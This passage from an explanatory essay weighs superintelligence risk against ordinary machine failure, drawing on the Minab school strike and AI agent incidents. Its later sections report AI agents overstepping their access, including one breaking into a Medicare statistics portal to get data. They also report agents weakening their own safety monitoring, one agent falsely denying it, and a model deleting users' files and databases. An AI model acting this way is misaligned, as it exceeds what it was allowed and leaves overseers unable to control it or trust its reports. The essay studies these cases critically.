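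Ng's remarks about software becoming sentient or turning evil don't address Bostrom's argument, because the paperclip machine does neither. The objection that nobody can make an unknown machine safe is much stronger, and it applies whether or not the machine is conscious.

Russell had several answers. In remarks that Alexander collected in 2015, he compared AI with nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is one of the main problems of the research itself and isn't left to somebody else. He also liked to tell how Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but not how often this happens. Fusion power, by contrast, has been expected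 for about seventy years and has still not arrived. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell turned Ng's comparison around. He argued that the world was already spending heavily on getting to human-level AI, so the situation was more like planning to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe.

*Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) gave another answer. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that safety research should begin anyway because it would need several decades.

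Most researchers sided with Ng on this question and with Russell on the danger. In Grace's first survey, 70% agreed that Russell's argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, and only 11% said it was not a real problem. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8% thought it was more valuable. Alexander suggested that they had accepted the argument without being moved by it. Or they may have agreed with Ng that there was not yet much to do.

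The years since have favoured starting work early, because Ng was wrong about the time available. He had talked of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and repeated the figure at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Yet he had himself given reason to doubt it. He had written that everyone hoped for a breakthrough and nobody could predict when it would come, and he had named learning from unlabelled data as a promising direction. Language models learn this way, by predicting the next piece of ordinary text, and they were drafting essays within a few years.

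He was closer to right about the difficulty of preparing for an unknown machine. Much early safety theory was about an agent with one explicit goal written into it, and it applies poorly to today's systems, which learn their behaviour from examples and feedback. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which had worked on such theory for longer than almost anyone, announced in 2024 that it was shifting its effort to policy and public communication. The early work that most clearly proved useful was more practical. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about long-term safety, showed that people could train a program by repeatedly choosing the better of two attempts. A version of that method helped to make ChatGPT usable five years later. It also made AI more commercially valuable, so its overall effect on safety is disputable.

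The work still undone is an argument for having started earlier. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that automated research could push AI beyond our ability to understand or control it, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately. Ng's argument never really applied to treaties and methods of inspection, because they depend little on how a particular network works. People could have begun work on them in 2015 without knowing what the machines would be like.

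Neither man has changed his view much. In 2023 Russell signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and then a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same year, Ng said he could not see how AI would cause extinction, and accused large companies of encouraging the fear because heavy regulation would hurt their smaller competitors.

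### Were there two camps?

Press coverage in 2015 often set worried outsiders such as Musk and Hawking against calm experts such as Ng. Alexander thought this contrast was false and published a list of researchers to show that experts were worried too. The list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on Slate Star Codex, includes Russell; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Richard Sutton, co-author of the main textbook on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error; Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks; and David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. McAllester recalled John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, saying that when people asked him when human-level AI would come, he told them between five and five hundred years. McAllester thought this uncertainty was a reason to consider the problem.

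Alexander looked for people who expected either an extreme risk or an early transformation, so not everyone on the list was alarmed. Moravec expected robots to replace us as our evolutionary heirs and welcomed the prospect. A list of names cannot show how common a view is, but this one does refute the claim that no real expert was worried. Legg had predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s and that many people would not accept that it had happened.

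Alexander also noticed that the sceptics kept saying that nobody was near human-level AI and that banning AI research would be foolish. He agreed with both points, and said the leaders of the movement the sceptics were criticising did too.

The results of more recent surveys depend heavily on the question asked. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that "our survey suggests not". But an open question like this identifies only people's main worry, and someone who names misinformation may also think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a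 new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is very different from the attitude of 2016, though a person can want slower development without expecting disaster.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think better data has not ended the argument because the two sides disagree mainly about how technology changes over the long run. Those who expect a transformation tend to see accelerating progress as the normal course of history, while doubters expect each technology to level off. Technical expertise does not settle that disagreement. Their explanation cannot be complete, however, since researchers brought their forecasts forward by 13 years within a year or so of seeing better machines.

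The most interesting sceptics today accept nearly everything about the technology that Bostrom's critics once denied. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI transformative and expects it to keep improving quickly, but argues that its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change, which is slowly. AI may find new drugs much faster, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the useful questions start there, such as whether regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe. Calling AI transformative is less of a retreat than it may seem, because Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had already described AI as "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are.

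They also doubt that AI is as close to automating its own development as Lifland and colleagues believe. AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on long, untidy work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that no superhuman AI researcher exists now, but weaker evidence about whether one will exist next year. AI could also speed up human researchers a great deal without being able to write an acceptable paper alone.

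Slow institutions also delay AI's benefits more than its harms. A hospital needs approval before it uses a new drug, but a criminal doesn't need approval to break into the hospital's computers with AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments and companies to work much harder on withstanding attacks and accidents, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

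## Was ordinary machine failure the better thing to worry about?

In the passage that Slashdot quotes, Achenbach illustrated superstupidity, his near-term worry, with oil wells that blow out, reactors that melt down and rockets that explode. He asked how intelligent machines might fail and how catastrophic the failures might be. Conn similarly asked that day how much destruction could follow from "something as simple as an error in the algorithm".

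The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are. Their parts interact in ways that no one person fully understands, so engineers can guard only against the failures they have thought of. One failure also sets off the next before anyone can step in, and automation makes this worse because it is so fast. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital put new software on only seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, far more than a confused human trader could have lost before a colleague noticed.

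Bostrom's argument depends on a system capable enough to keep pursuing a badly chosen goal when people try to stop it. Even a quite limited machine can cause superstupidity, which requires only error, haste and misplaced trust. A machine that fails because it is bad at its job should also fail less often as it improves, whereas the danger Bostrom describes grows with ability.

Achenbach's warning about superstupidity was a very safe forecast. Complex systems had always failed, and he gave no date or scale, so the warning was about as hard to prove wrong as Musk's "risk of something seriously dangerous" on its loosest reading. A fairer test is whether superstupidity describes the harm that AI has since done, or helped to do, better than superintelligence does.

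### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Other counts run from 157 to more than 170. The attackers struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. This software, from the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports and lets officers plan strikes on one screen.

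American responsibility for the strike is fairly well established. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that military investigators had provisionally reached that conclusion by 11 March, and that the strike relied on outdated targeting data. But the Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November, so the public account depends heavily on what officials have told reporters.

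The fullest explanation of the mistake is in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which draws on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list the American military had compiled over decades. Analysts missed the new walls and separate entrance visible in satellite images. They also missed public information about the school, which was available even in Iranian business listings, or failed to enter it in the targeting database. Reviewers normally recheck each target a day or two before a strike and can ask for software to compare old and new images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested that comparison. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military's databases were faulty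 and that somebody had left a note identifying the site as a school.

The role of AI is disputed. O'Connor cites press reports that blame over-reliance on it, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, but this is not an official finding. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven also used Anthropic's language model, Claude, to summarise documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not know what part Claude played in the strike (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026).

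These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Maven could have recommended the site because a list compiled by people wrongly described it as purely military, and an officer could then have approved it because Maven recommended it. It is unclear whether the software left people with less time, or less inclination, to check. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what they are about to strike. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many teams were working at once. If planners had chosen this target long before the war, they had years to notice the school, and haste on the day explains only part of the failure.

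Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian casualties, gave O'Connor a more convincing explanation of how AI could make such mistakes worse. In his experience, civilians often die because of "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and AI that merely copies what the military already does will make that kind of error faster. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Checking may be difficult. When Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) investigated a different attack, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI.

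Minab fits superstupidity whichever account is right, since nothing in it required a machine with a goal. It is weaker evidence that *intelligent* machines are the problem. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed sailors. More automation might have saved the school, because a program could have compared the target list with an online map. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope automation will prevent such mistakes, and Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the first American experiments with AI targeting, in Somalia, had reduced civilian harm. It rose when the technology arrived, though the timing alone cannot show that AI was the cause.

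### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency, then got into the Medicare site in the early hours of 19 June. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards that its public models normally have.

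The break-in is undisputed, and the Australian government has confirmed that the agent reached non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings and had created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or passwords, or deleted anything. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The full extent of the break-in is less clear. Three other government systems may have been affected, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, and much of what the public knows about the agent's actions comes from OpenAI,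 which ran it.

People then took 83 days to pass on the news. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after going back over billions of test and training runs. They waited about another month before emailing the Australian agency responsible, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody looked at the email for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

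The delay and the security hole in a public website are both very familiar kinds of superstupidity. The break-in is harder to classify, because the agent found a real weakness and exploited it competently, rather than malfunctioning as Knight Capital's software did. Its reported task was only to do research, but breaking into the site was a way to get more data, which would help with that task. Bostrom had predicted that even planners with dull goals would seek resources in this way.

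The break-in was still a small example. The agent was looking for health statistics, it was nowhere near superintelligent, and there is no sign that it tried to keep its access. The break-in also came 19 months after Musk's last deadline for something "seriously dangerous", and with no known victims, it would hardly have met that description.

### When capable agents overstep

The Medicare agent was one of many. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the middle of October, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It had not disclosed another case, in which agents took over a German-language wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company left it out because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI has since called for standards on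 when companies should disclose such incidents.

On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. It said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Neither superstupidity nor Bostrom's fear describes this well. The agents were good at their work, but they were far from superintelligent, their instructions were ordinary, and nobody has shown that they had any aim beyond finishing the job. An agent might misjudge how far its permission goes, like a new employee who is told to clear out a corridor and throws away the fire extinguisher. Or its training might have rewarded finished tasks so heavily that it treats every safeguard as an obstacle. These two causes can look the same from outside,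 so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep records of what their agents did and which tools they used, and give those records to investigators on request. Records may not be enough, though, since OpenAI could study its own agents and was still unsure.

Over-persistence is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if the unwanted behaviour comes from the same quality that makes a model useful, a better model won't necessarily behave better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence helps a model solve long, difficult problems but also gives it more opportunities to do things nobody wants. OpenAI had paused its staff's access to one such model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, and restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

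Some failures should become rarer as models improve. In July, developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and whole databases without permission. An automatically written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) attributes this to the model misinterpreting users' instructions and permissions. A model that understood its users better would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. But if an agent treats monitoring as an obstacle, greater ability might only make it better at evading that monitoring.

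Achenbach's word "opposite" was misleading from the start, because Bostrom's paperclip machine combines great ability with a stupid mistake. A Slashdot commenter saw this in 2015, recalling a talk in which the speaker combined superstupidity with AI to get a factory that would not stop making paperclips.

People who think the near-term worry was the right one can point to the harm so far. If AI contributed to the deaths at Minab, it did so through old data and poor checking, and none of the known incidents involving the agents has done nearly as much harm. The remedies are also available now: better databases, more time for reviewers, and someone to read the email. This case is strong for the present but bears less on Bostrom's worry, because a catastrophe that depends on much more capable machines would not show up in casualty figures beforehand.

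People who see the agents' behaviour as an early form of what Bostrom described have better evidence than anyone had in 2015. He had to argue from theory that a system with a harmless task might seek access it was not given, or interfere with its controls. Agents have now done both, and according to ABC News one of them falsely denied it afterwards, which is hard to explain by persistence alone. Such failures will not necessarily grow into a loss of control, because companies may learn to train them away, just as engineers have fixed many other faults.

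The published cases cannot show whether AI agents are behaving better or worse over time. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The split mostly reflects which company published more, and a rise in the total could mean either that agents were behaving worse or that companies were being more honest.

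So far people have been able to stop the agents, whereas Bostrom's paperclip machine could not be stopped. OpenAI could withdraw a model from its staff, and Australian officials could repair their website. OpenAI took nearly two months to notice the Medicare break-in, but the delay did little harm because the agent had not tried to stay in the system.
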